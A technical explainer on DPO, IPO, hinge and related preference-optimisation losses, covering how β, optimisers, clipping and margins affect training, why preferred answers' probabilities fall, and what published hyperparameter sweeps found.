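Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the first step 50 times smaller for DPO and 50 times larger for the library form of IPO. The conference form of IPO has the same initial push at every β, as DPO does after Kruzhilov's rescaling. Dividing the hinge loss by β would also make its initial push constant, at 1.

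To see what this means for a training run of fixed length, return to the earlier example in which one pair repeats and each step changes Δ by a tenth of the push. After 1,000 steps the margins are:

| Loss | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.3 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| IPO, library | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| IPO, conference | 1 | 5 | 43 |
| IPO, third form | 1 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
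| Squared loss of Tang and colleagues | 2 | 8.6 | 2.0 |

Hinge at β = 0.01 has a target margin of 100 but reaches only 1% of it in 1,000 steps. Its margin after a fixed number of steps is the smaller of the distance it can cover (100β in this example) and its target (1/β). These are equal at β = 0.1, where hinge's margin also peaks. The third form of IPO behaves similarly. At β = 0.01 it ends at a margin of 1.0, while the library form ends at 50, although both formulas have the same minimum. Two researchers could therefore use "IPO with β = 0.01" and reach opposite conclusions about whether a small β lets the model move.

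With plain gradient descent, a very small β makes DPO and hinge train too slowly, but it can make training unstable in library IPO. Each library IPO step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap at every β, so a smaller β always leads to a larger margin. But the gap is much wider at small β, and the first step at β = 0.01 raises Δ by 10 units. The example's straight-line approximation would not hold for a step that large in a real model, because the gradients change as the weights move.

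### What Adam hides

Adam, the usual optimiser, cancels most of these differences in scale. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its square, and changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+10^{-8}}.$$

If changing β scales every gradient by the same factor, it scales m and √v by that factor too, so Adam's step stays the same as long as √v is much larger than 10⁻⁸. Initial pushes of 0.005 and 100 then lead to first steps of almost the same size. Hugging Face's trainer uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, by default.

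Published settings are consistent with this. The configurations in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* combine values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 with learning rates mostly between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the rates don't rise as β falls. For example, one method uses β = 0.001 with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and another uses β = 0.1 with a rate of 10⁻⁶. This is only suggestive because the methods differ in other ways, but plain gradient descent would require much larger adjustments to the learning rate.

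The cancellation fails when the gradients are so small that the 10⁻⁸ in the denominator matters. Kruzhilov defines the threshold for this as the β at which the 10⁻⁸ term halves the step, and estimates it from logged gradients. At the start of training, the threshold was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on the Anthropic dialogues. By the end, it had fallen to 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ respectively because the gradients had grown. β is usually between 0.01 and 0.2, and even 0.01 is about 900 times the highest of these thresholds.

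In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, the model stayed near the reference at β of 10⁻⁶ and below, with KL divergence close to zero, while a run at β = 0.001 learned clearly. The threshold doesn't fully explain this, because the formula predicts that the first steps at β = 10⁻⁶ are still about 60% of their full size, which should hardly stop training. The estimate may be off because it uses a typical gradient size for all weights, whereas the 10⁻⁸ constant in AdamW's denominator slows weights with smaller gradients much more.

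As with the different forms of IPO, the scale matters when a developer adds a cross-entropy term, because lowering β then weakens the DPO loss relative to that term. Adam also cannot cancel the effect in methods that change β from batch to batch. By default it averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps, so it adjusts too slowly.

### What gradient clipping hides

Gradient clipping shrinks the gradient for a whole batch to a set length if it is longer than that, without changing its direction. The default limit in Hugging Face's trainer is 1.

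Whether the limit matters depends on β and on the model. Kruzhilov's measurements on HelpSteer3 imply an initial gradient length of about 125β for DPO with Qwen3-4B. A limit of 1 would take effect above β = 0.008, and at β = 0.1 it would reduce the first gradient about twelvefold. Hinge's initial gradient is twice as large, so the limit would take effect above β = 0.004. Library IPO with the same model would start at a length of 250/β, which is 2,500 at β = 0.1 and above the limit at any commonly used β. For Mamba-2, the DPO gradient length was only about 3.4β, so it would stay below the limit up to β = 0.29.

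With plain gradient descent, every batch whose gradient norm exceeds the clipping limit produces a step of the same length, so β affects step size only below the limit. In a sweep of β, DPO's training speed can therefore rise in proportion to β at first, then stop depending on it once the gradients are large enough to be clipped.

Clipping doesn't change each pair's share of the total push within a batch. In a batch of 23 new pairs and one outlier at Δ = −50, with β = 0.1, the outlier accounts for 32% of the total push under library IPO and 8% under DPO, both before and after clipping. Clipping does limit the influence of one batch relative to others. This effect remains under Adam, which would cancel a constant reduction but not one that varies between batches. Early in IPO training, nearly every batch would exceed the limit, so a batch far from its targets would have no more influence than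 one much closer to them.

Hugging Face's trainer logs the gradient length before clipping, so developers can check how often the limit takes effect at each β.

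## What happens to the probability of the preferred answer

Δ is the difference between the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers, so all three losses can decrease while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls by more.

In the earlier example, the reference model gave "blue" a log-probability of −2 and "green" −3. The table shows two trained models that both have Δ = 5.

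| | "blue" (preferred) | "green" (rejected) | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 13.5% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Model A (log-probabilities −1 and −7) | 36.8% | 0.1% | 63.1% |
| Model B (log-probabilities −4 and −10) | 1.8% | 0.005% | 98.2% |

At β = 0.1, both models have a DPO loss of 0.47, a hinge loss of 0.5 and an IPO loss of zero. Model A is what a developer would hope for. Model B has almost stopped giving either answer, and the loss on this pair doesn't determine what it writes instead.

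The average log-probability of the preferred answers can fall even as training reduces the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

### Why both probabilities can fall together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the condition for a fall. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. Any loss that depends only on Δ moves the weights along $g_w-g_l$, so a small step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

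$$\delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l,\qquad \delta\log\pi(y_l)\propto g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

The preferred answer's change minus the rejected answer's is $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step can't reduce the margin. But the preferred answer becomes more likely only if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$. If $g_w$ has length 2, $g_l$ has length 3 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, their inner product is 4.8. The preferred answer then changes by 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 and the rejected one by 4.8 − 9 = −4.2. Swapping the two lengths would make both answers more likely. Yuan and colleagues find that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, which makes it common for both answers to become less likely.

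The condition is the same for all three losses until a pair passes its target. IPO then reverses the step, so both answers in this example would regain some probability.

The gradients for the preferred and rejected answers point in similar directions when the answers share wording. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of short statements. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", it became less likely, and with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement", its probability fell further. Training pushes the probability of the shared ending up after the right word and down after the wrong one. In their analysis, the ending is somewhat less likely after the wrong word, and less likely tokens have larger gradients, so the downward push is stronger.

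Similarity between answers in different pairs may add to the fall in probability. In an experiment from *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one DPO step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one, but it also raised the probability of other answers with a similar meaning. The paper suggests that this effect may explain why preferred answers lose probability in larger datasets. This could happen, for example, if a preferred answer resembles the rejected answers in other pairs.

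### Where the lost probability goes

Shared wording and spillover can't fully explain the effect, because Razin and colleagues produced it with one prompt and one-word answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt, at the point of the largest fall.

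| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Among the words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes" |

They report similar results with IPO, so the cause is not specific to the logistic loss.

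The first row is harmless, since "yes" and "Yes" mean the same thing. In the third row, training the model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it say "Yes". Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors the model uses to score possible next words. Raising Δ moves the model's internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction can favour an unrelated or opposite word. Yuan and colleagues' proof that one-word answers behave well assumes that only the last layer learns, which keeps this internal state fixed, so the two results don't conflict.

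The same thing can happen with full-length answers. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### Likelihood, answer quality and diversity

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether it is worth keeping the probability of preferred answers high. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, for one pass over the data. The datasets were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs that included conversation, code and safety. They tried six values of β for DPO and six for IPO, and six weights for a likelihood term added to the hinge loss.

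The experiment's hinge loss uses SLiC-HF's ranking term with its original margin of 1, but averages log-probabilities over tokens, whereas its DPO and IPO losses sum them. The preferred answer reaches the margin when its tokens are, on average, about 2.7 times as likely as those of the rejected answer. The added term pushes the preferred answer's probability above its reference value. The experiment therefore shows how the strength of that term affects the hinge loss, not how the margin does.

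A private reward model scored each model's answers to 433 prompts and those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models. The difference in reward gave a win probability, which served as the measure of quality. Win probability was usually highest when the preferred answers had a middling likelihood, not when they were most likely and the rejected answers least likely. In the DPO and IPO runs, very large gaps between the two likelihoods coincided with falling win probability after about 1,000 steps. For both model sizes, a quadratic curve fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. An improvement this large from one extra coefficient suggests that the relationship is curved, even though a quadratic always fits at least as well as a line.

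Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a slightly lower likelihood to more diverse output. Among models trained with the same loss, those that gave the preferred answers less probability used a wider range of word sequences across prompts. However, models with a higher likelihood scored better on two factual question-answering benchmarks. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which measures word overlap, so "Senegal" scores 100% but a correct full sentence about Dakar's location scores 8.7%. The trend was similar on one benchmark when GPT-4o was used as a more flexible judge.

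These correlations are across checkpoints from the same training runs, so likelihood also reflects how long and how strongly each model was trained. The results resemble the rise and fall in quality that other studies plot against KL divergence, and they can't separate the effect of likelihood from that of general drift from the reference model.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens:

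- **Falling entropy.** Entropy is highest when the ten tokens are equally likely. Under DPO and IPO it rose at first, as alternatives caught up with the tokens of the preferred answers. Later it fell, which they interpret as other tokens becoming dominant. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability.
- **Falling total probability.** If the ten tokens together lose probability, the model samples more often from unlikely tokens, and its answers become more random. It may, for example, switch language in the middle of an answer.

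The losses differed here. In the hinge runs with the smaller model on UltraFeedback, entropy kept rising while the total probability of the top ten tokens fell, so only the second sign gave a warning. Shi and colleagues suggest that the different regularisation may be responsible, which is plausible. But their hinge loss also averages over tokens and has no reference model in its ranking term, so the difference can't be credited to the shape of the loss. The evidence for the second sign is also narrower, because it did not appear on the private dataset with either model. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold, but don't give a value for it.

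Measurements by Yan and colleagues also suggest that a small fall in the preferred answer's probability need not do harm. They trained two models with DPO on mathematics problems, taking the preferred and rejected answers from different sources in four combinations. The preferred answers lost probability in only one combination, where both answers came from the larger of the two models. For the 13-billion-parameter model, their average log-probability per token fell from −0.918 to −0.968. That combination also gave the best results, with the share of solutions given full marks rising from 32.2% to 37.1%. In the other three, the preferred answers gained probability, and the share was between 26.8% and 32.9%. A rising probability is therefore not a reliable sign of better answers, although the results don't show that the fall helped, because the source of the data changed too.

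Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed that the preferred answer's probability falls under DPO and has focused on preventing this. In the vision-language models studied in *ACPO* (2026), the preferred answer's implicit reward rose briefly, then declined markedly after step 1,000. The paper proposes an asymmetric constraint that keeps this reward fairly steady, so that training acts mostly on the rejected answer. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a two-level training procedure, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the divergence used in DPO. Like the 2024 papers, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links the problem to pairs with similar answers. This recent work treats the fall as a problem, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that only a large fall is one.

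### When the trained model still favours the rejected answer

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* defines a model's ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Most of the preference-trained models examined in the paper had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. In a DPO run with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because training widened the margins of pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

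Let c be the reference model's log-probability lead for the rejected answer. The trained model's lead for the preferred answer is Δ − c, so it ranks the pair correctly only when Δ is at least c. For DPO, the loss on the pair must therefore fall to log(1 + e^(−βc)) or below. For IPO, the target margin of 1/(2β) must exceed c, so β must be below 1/(2c). For hinge, β must be below 1/c.

| Reference lead for the rejected answer, c | DPO loss needed at β = 0.1 | Hinge: β must be below | IPO: β must be below |
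|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

When c is smaller than IPO's target, a pair can be ranked correctly without reaching the target exactly. With β = 0.1 and c = 3, the target is 5, and an IPO loss below 4 guarantees the right ranking because it puts Δ between 3 and 7. Disagreement among judges makes the condition stricter. If 80% of them prefer the answer, IPO's best margin is 0.3/β, so with c = 8, β must be below about 0.038.

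Lowering β until every ranking changes would be a mistake, because c depends heavily on length. If the tokens in both answers have an average log-probability of −1, a preferred answer of 300 tokens trails a rejected answer of 100 tokens by 200 units. IPO would need β below 0.0025 to reverse the order. Length also lowers the reported accuracies. The DPO-trained model Zephyr 7B ranked 42% of the pairs in one dataset correctly by total probability and 54% by average probability per token. The paper suggests giving each pair its own margin, based on the reference model's lead.

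Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean better answers. In the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving.

### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to add −λ log π(y_w|x) to the loss, as SLiC-HF does with its cross-entropy term. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 added a term of this kind. If s is the size of the push on Δ, the preferred answer now gains when

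$$g_w\!\cdot g_l<\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{s}\Big)\|g_w\|^2.$$

In the example with gradients of lengths 2 and 3, λ must be more than 0.2 times the push. For a new pair at β = 0.1, that means a λ above 0.01 for DPO, 0.02 for hinge and 2 for IPO in its library form. A weight that works for DPO may therefore do almost nothing for IPO. Because the answers share wording, too large a weight can also make the rejected answer more likely, as happens in the example when λ equals the push.

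Yuan and colleagues observed the expected effect on Reddit summaries. Under DPO and length-averaged IPO, the log-probabilities of both answers fell, but under SLiC-HF and three other losses with such a term, the preferred answers' log-probabilities rose. They also derived a way to avoid choosing λ. If the preferred answer's gradient is weighted by $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ relative to the rejected one's, the preferred answer's log-probability can't fall and the rejected one's can't rise. In the example, this weight is 1.5, and the two changes become +1.2 and −1.8.

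Keeping the preferred answer likely does not ensure better output. Shi and colleagues added a term for this purpose to DPO, testing four weights at each of three values of β. Performance hardly changed when the term had little effect on the likelihood, and could still get worse when the term raised it. Razin and colleagues prevented the loss of refusals more effectively by removing pairs whose answers were too similar. Their similarity score compares the model's internal states for the two answers in the same way that Yuan and colleagues' condition compares gradients.

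### Calibrating each answer separately

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each answer its own target. Let a and b be the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers relative to the reference model, so that Δ = a − b. Their method adds the following to the DPO loss, whose own coefficient they set to 1:

$$\Big(a-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(b+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2=\frac12\Big(\Delta-\frac1\beta\Big)^2+\frac12(a+b)^2.$$

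The right-hand side has two terms. One is a squared loss on the margin, like IPO's but with twice the target. The other penalises the sum of the two changes, which none of the original losses constrains. In the example with "blue" and "green", models A and B have the same margin, but the sum penalty is 4.5 for A and 40.5 for B.

The targets are easier to reach for long answers than for short ones. At β = 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability should rise by 5, which multiplies its probability by 148. "Blue" started at a log-probability of −2, so it can gain at most 2, whereas a 100-token answer can reach the target with an average gain of 0.05 per token.

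In Xiao and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback, the preferred answers' implicit reward fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the starting model scored 28.1%, the DPO model 21.8% and the Cal-DPO model 34.9%. They also trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human preferences. The table gives the average of two win rates judged by GPT-4, against the SFT model's answers and against the dataset's preferred answers. DPOP is a variant of DPO that adds a penalty only when the preferred answer's probability falls below its probability under the reference model.

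| Method | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| DPOP | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5% | 69.1% |

The plain likelihood term reduced the win rate on both datasets, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding. Cal-DPO's gain could come from either the squared loss on the margin or the penalty on the sum. Xiao and colleagues also added calibration to IPO and to the reference-normalised hinge, and both improved on the dialogues. IPO already has a squared loss on the margin, so its improvement suggests that the sum penalty itself helps. But with the same β in both parts, calibration also raises IPO's target margin from 5 to 6.7 at β = 0.1, which could also explain the improvement.

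## Experiments that sweep β, the margin and the learning rate

The best β in published sweeps ranges from 0.01 to about 10. Some of this spread comes from differences in the loss formulas, and the rest from the data, the length of training and how each study measures quality.

### Summary quality at different values of β

Tang and colleagues compared six losses on Reddit summaries, trying a range of β values and two learning rates for each. The models they trained had 110 million parameters. A model with 11 billion parameters relabelled the preference pairs and later judged the results, so the labels and the evaluation followed the same standard. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with a test every 2,000 steps. The score was the share of 256 prompts on which the larger model rated the trained model's summary above one from a strong fixed opponent.

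For every loss, the win rate rose as the model moved away from its reference, then fell as KL divergence kept growing. Researchers call this fall over-optimisation, meaning that the model fits the preference data more closely while its answers get worse. The six losses reached similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences, but with different values of β.

Tang and colleagues estimated the best result at each β by taking the 90th percentile of the win rates during training. This estimate peaked near β = 1 for the squared loss and for a truncated version of it that is flat beyond the target, and near β = 10 for most of the other losses, including DPO and hinge. In their notation, β = 1 gives the squared loss a target margin of 1 (equivalent to β = 0.5 in library code), while β = 10 gives hinge a target of 0.1.

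Hinge and squared loss have the same target at the same β here, so the target alone can't explain why their best β values differ. The way a pair approaches its target may also matter. Both squared losses push a pair less as it nears the target, whereas hinge pushes at full strength until the pair reaches it, so updates for similar pairs can carry the pair well past. A smaller target would compensate for this. The KL measurements are consistent with this explanation. At large β, models trained with the squared losses stayed closest to the reference, followed by hinge and then DPO.

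The quadratic approximation predicts that the best β for DPO is twice the best β for the squared loss in this notation. The plotted peaks suggest a factor nearer 10. But in a separate breakdown for DPO alone, Tang and colleagues put the best overall performance near β = 1, which would make the factor 1. At β = 0.01 the DPO models drifted far from the reference and got worse, and at β = 100 they stayed too close to it to reach their best win rate.

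A second experiment trained the models on the original human labels. PaLM 2, a Google language model, compared 2,000 of their summaries with those of the SFT model. Almost every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, about a tenth of the earlier values. Human labels contain more disagreement than the labels of a single model, and disagreement reduces the margin at which DPO and IPO settle, so the models may have needed a smaller β to move equally far. But the judge and the comparison model also changed, and either could have shifted the best β.

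### Larger models and earlier peaks

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also varied model size in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and the reference-normalised hinge. They tried seven values of β for each combination of size and loss, for a total of 63 runs. Each run made one pass over 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts.

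Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a small β usually reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. A sweep that tests only final models could therefore reject a value of β that had produced a good model early in the run.

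At the same β, the smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. DPO and hinge behaved alike, while models trained with IPO drifted less at the same β and lost less quality. The largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

The formulas predict IPO's smaller drift. Rafailov and colleagues also set IPO's target at 1/β, so on a pair with 80% agreement its best margin is 0.6/β, against 1.39/β for DPO. A lower β would have moved the IPO models further from the reference, perhaps into the same decline. The result shows that IPO is safer at a given β, which is useful to a developer who can't run a hyperparameter search. It doesn't show that IPO gives better answers at a given distance from the reference.

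One curve described the relationship for all three losses. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the win rate roughly follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where a and b are fitted constants. Earlier work had found this form for RLHF with a separate reward model. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a ratio a/b of 2 means a peak at d = 2.7, or a KL divergence of 7.4. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a peak more firmly than this particular formula.

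With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about three percentage points. Small differences between neighbouring values of β could therefore be noise, but the rise and fall in win rate across many runs is hard to attribute to chance. Rafailov and colleagues also found this pattern for DPO and the hinge loss with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues.

When they plotted the win rate against the fall in the preferred answers' log-probability, it followed a similar curve, rising at first and then declining. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that only a large fall does harm. Their own SFT models had learned to imitate preferred answers, so the average fall is roughly KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the KL divergence averaged over the reference model's answers.

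Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward under DPO. Length explained more of the reward in smaller models and in models that stayed closer to the reference, so a large β did not prevent every kind of drift. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature of the data. Penalising length while training the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but quality still fell at high divergence.

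They also trained a small recurrent network on an artificial task in which each answer was a path through a tree of choices. The network first learned three example paths, then trained on a single preference between two of them. With all three losses, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths outside the preference data. Repeated DPO runs at β = 0.1 were noisy. The test exaggerates the problem because one pair constrains a model very little, but it shows that raising β doesn't by itself determine where the lost probability goes.

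### How sensitive hinge is to its margin

Liu and colleagues tried loss coefficients of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 on Reddit summaries. For the reference-normalised hinge, these correspond to target margins of 200, 20 and 2. The middle value gave the highest win rate. However, the same reward model labelled the training pairs and measured the win rate, so the measure could favour models that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The best margin also remains uncertain over a wide range because the tested values were a factor of ten apart.

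The sampling procedure that produced the training pairs in this test has its own coefficient, here called c. Liu and colleagues drew 64 answers from the SFT model and kept eight, accepting an answer with reward r with probability e^((r − r_max)/c), where r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. An answer with a reward one unit below r_max has a 13.5% chance of acceptance at c = 0.5 and an 82% chance at c = 5. They tried c = 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 worked best.

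In the derivation of DPO, c and β are the same number, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Here the best values were c = 0.5 for sampling and β = 0.05 for the loss. The test is rough, because each coefficient varied while the other stayed fixed, but it suggests that the best β for a loss need not be the one that describes the desired balance between reward and KL divergence.

Liu and colleagues also compared the normalised hinge with DPO's logistic loss, both at 0.05, on pairs from three sources. The table gives the win rate (%) against the SFT target texts, as judged by a large language model, and human raters' average quality score on a scale from 1 to 5.

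| Data and source of pairs | Logistic, win rate | Hinge, win rate | Logistic, human rating | Hinge, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, existing human pairs | 67.7 | 66.6 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Summaries, SFT samples | 69.0 | 68.5 | 3.74 | 3.68 |
| Summaries, rejection sampling | 71.9 | 70.8 | 4.02 | 3.97 |
| Dialogues, existing human pairs | 24.0 | 22.9 | 3.04 | 3.33 |
| Dialogues, SFT samples | 39.6 | 36.0 | 3.21 | 3.56 |
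| Dialogues, rejection sampling | 41.0 | 38.6 | 3.37 | 3.60 |

The logistic loss did better in the language model evaluation in all six rows, while the human raters gave hinge higher marks on the dialogues. The raters saw answers from the two losses in separate tasks, so small differences in the ratings are unreliable. Liu and colleagues conclude that the losses perform similarly. On the dialogues, replacing the existing pairs with samples from the SFT model raised the win rate by 13 to 16 points, far more than any difference between the losses.

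SLiC's original loss also has a weight λ on its cross-entropy term. The win rate on summaries stayed between 67.3% and 67.8% with weights of 0, 0.5, 5, 50 and 500. This is surprising because a weight of 500 in the published formula should make the cross-entropy term dominate the ranking term. The code may have scaled the two terms differently, so the result is weak evidence that no value of λ hurts performance.

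*RePO* tests more values of the margin m, but applies them to a different quantity, M, which is the preferred answer's lead in average log-probability per token, computed without a reference model. Its loss is max(0, m − M). At m = 0.4, a pair stops contributing to the loss once the preferred answer's tokens are on average about 1.5 times as likely as the rejected answer's. For two answers of 200 tokens each, this is a total log-probability lead of 80.

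The experiments used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with six margins from 0 to 1. As the margin m increased, win rates rose and then fell on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, which also uses prompts judged by a language model. The paper describes performance as highly sensitive to the margin. The average lead on the training pairs kept growing with m even as win rates fell, so the decline did not come from a failure to learn the pairs.

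This loss trains the model even at m = 0, unlike a hinge on Δ with no margin, because M starts at a different value for each pair and every pair in which the rejected answer is more likely per token still gives a gradient. At m = 0.4, the share of pairs beyond the margin rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400 of a 467-step run. The model reached its best performance although about half the pairs gave no gradient. Gradually lowering the margin from 1.0 to 0.2 during training did better than any fixed margin in that comparison.

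Despite the sensitivity to hyperparameters, a fixed margin of 0.5 gave results close to those of a tuned rival method on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. One margin may work across these models because the loss averages over tokens. A single margin is unlikely to work for a hinge loss that sums over tokens when answer lengths vary widely.

SimPO instead applies the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−β(M − m))) to the same margin. Its results improved as β rose from 1 to 10 and levelled off close to those of the hinge. In SimPO, β only controls how sharp the cutoff is, because m sets its position, whereas in DPO one coefficient controls both.

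*RePO* also replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge on Δ that has its own margin. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.2% to 50.3% with Llama 3 and from 70.4% to 73.8% with Gemma 2. But the logistic loss scored slightly higher with Liu and colleagues' automatic judge, so neither loss was consistently better in these tests.

### Learning rate and β on five Qwen3 models

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that the field took some time after DPO's release to find settings that worked, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates". The sweeps by Tang, Rafailov and their colleagues used at most two learning rates, so they provide little evidence about how the learning rate interacts with β.

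Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied the learning rate and β together. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 258,622 preference pairs from Dolci, the dataset behind Olmo 3. Each run made one pass over the data, or 2,031 steps, with AdamW. They tried 10 to 18 combinations per model, 70 in total. Every model was trained with the same nine combinations of learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ and β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, plus others that differed by model.

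They tested the models on four chat benchmarks, in which a language model judges the answers, and on seven automatically scored tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. One chat benchmark used Elo ratings, which are based on the Bradley–Terry model. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings in a grid of 16 were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate. If that gain belongs to the best setting, the worst setting produced a model about 119 points below the SFT model.

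The table gives the best learning rate and β for each model. The combined score weights all eleven benchmarks equally.

| Model | Chat benchmarks | Automatic tests | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
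| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 |

For chat, the best learning rate was at least ten times lower in the three larger models than in the two smaller ones. At 4B and 8B it was the lowest rate in the grid, so a lower one might have done better. At 14B, Mahadik and colleagues tested two lower rates, and both did worse. On the automatic tests, the larger models did best at higher rates than for chat, ten times higher at 8B and 14B. A developer who picks settings by one group of benchmarks may therefore get worse results on the other.

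The best β was 0.01 in 12 of the 15 entries. This was the lowest value tested, so the optimum may be lower. The highest was 0.08, tested only at 4B, so the sweep didn't include Hugging Face's default of 0.1. The results therefore favour the low end of a narrow range but don't establish the best β.

Each setting had only one training seed, so some closely ranked settings might swap places if the runs were repeated. Seed noise probably doesn't explain the 295-point range, but the winner in each row is less certain. Mahadik and colleagues estimated how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks by resampling the benchmarks within each group. On the nine shared settings, the winner on chat stayed the same in 52% to 94% of the resamples, depending on the model.

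### Why settings did not carry over

A common way to save computing power is to tune a small model and reuse its settings on a larger one. Mahadik and colleagues tested this by ranking the nine shared settings on the chat benchmarks at each size. The rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B correlated at 0.70, and those at 4B, 8B and 14B correlated with one another at 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13, so settings that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one.

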